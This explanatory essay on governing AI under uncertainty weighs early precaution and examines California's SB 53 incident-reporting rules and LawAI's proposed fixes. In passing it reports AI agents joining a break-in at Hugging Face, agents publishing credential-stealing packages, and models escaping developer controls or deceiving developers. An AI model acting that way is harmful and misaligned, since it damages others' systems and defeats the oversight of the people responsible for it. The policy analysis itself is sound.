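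- People can act as soon as they know. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, argues that governments will need years to build the institutions for this. A government might discover a danger after losing 30 and lose another 20 while it hires experts and passes a law. Building the institutions early would make waiting cheaper.
- Only the average cost matters, and one scale can measure everything. Many people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of disaster, and many would object to restrictions on freedom that no such scale captures.

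Even a wise precaution will often look wasteful, because the people who paid 10 for it see no harm whether or not the danger was real. In four cases out of five there was no danger, and in the fifth the precaution prevents the harm that was forecast.

### Rules that produce observations

A rule that helps people discover dangers sooner can be valuable even if it prevents no harm directly. Suppose that, without such a rule, people would discover the danger in the example only after losing 50. Their best option would be to act now, which costs 10. If the rule led to incident reports that revealed the danger after a loss of 30, waiting would cost 8 on average, so the rule would be worth up to 2.

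A demand for evidence can lead to a rule that produces it, as happened in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, insisting on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener announced that a new bill, SB 53, would follow the group's recommendations, and it became law later that year. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

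California's reporting duty has a serious gap, because most of it applies only after somebody is hurt. LawAI, a research institute, explains that developers must report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one only if it causes death or injury. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer can't judge with confidence whether the risk is materially higher.

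About 1,200 AI agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in and 700 of them joined the attack, but the known damage was to computer systems, not people. LawAI concludes that California's definition will often miss incidents of this kind. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the public and to regulators in the European Union, where the duty to report is broader but unclear. It did not report to those regulators a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public library of programs with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

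If the law requires developers to report only injuries, regulators will still learn of problems late, which the law should prevent. If one in 100 escapes from a developer's controls injures somebody, regulators will typically hear of the problem only after dozens of escapes. LawAI therefore recommends that developers report every case in which a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if it causes no harm. Developers would also report near misses, and the state could investigate.

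LawAI also suggests making developers report incidents with any of their general-purpose models. At present the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and public data don't show whether the model mainly responsible for the break-in was above that limit. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will probably become just as capable, and the limit will exclude more of the systems that matter. Bengio and colleagues warn about entrenched rules like this one. LawAI would also let officials add new kinds of reportable incident without new legislation.

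Some changes may come soon. Under an executive order, California officials are to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control, and in November the state published its next steps on safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Better definitions won't help with incidents that developers fail to notice, so LawAI also wants the law to require developers to make reasonable efforts to detect them. To estimate how common incidents are, forecasters would also need to know how often developers ran their agents.
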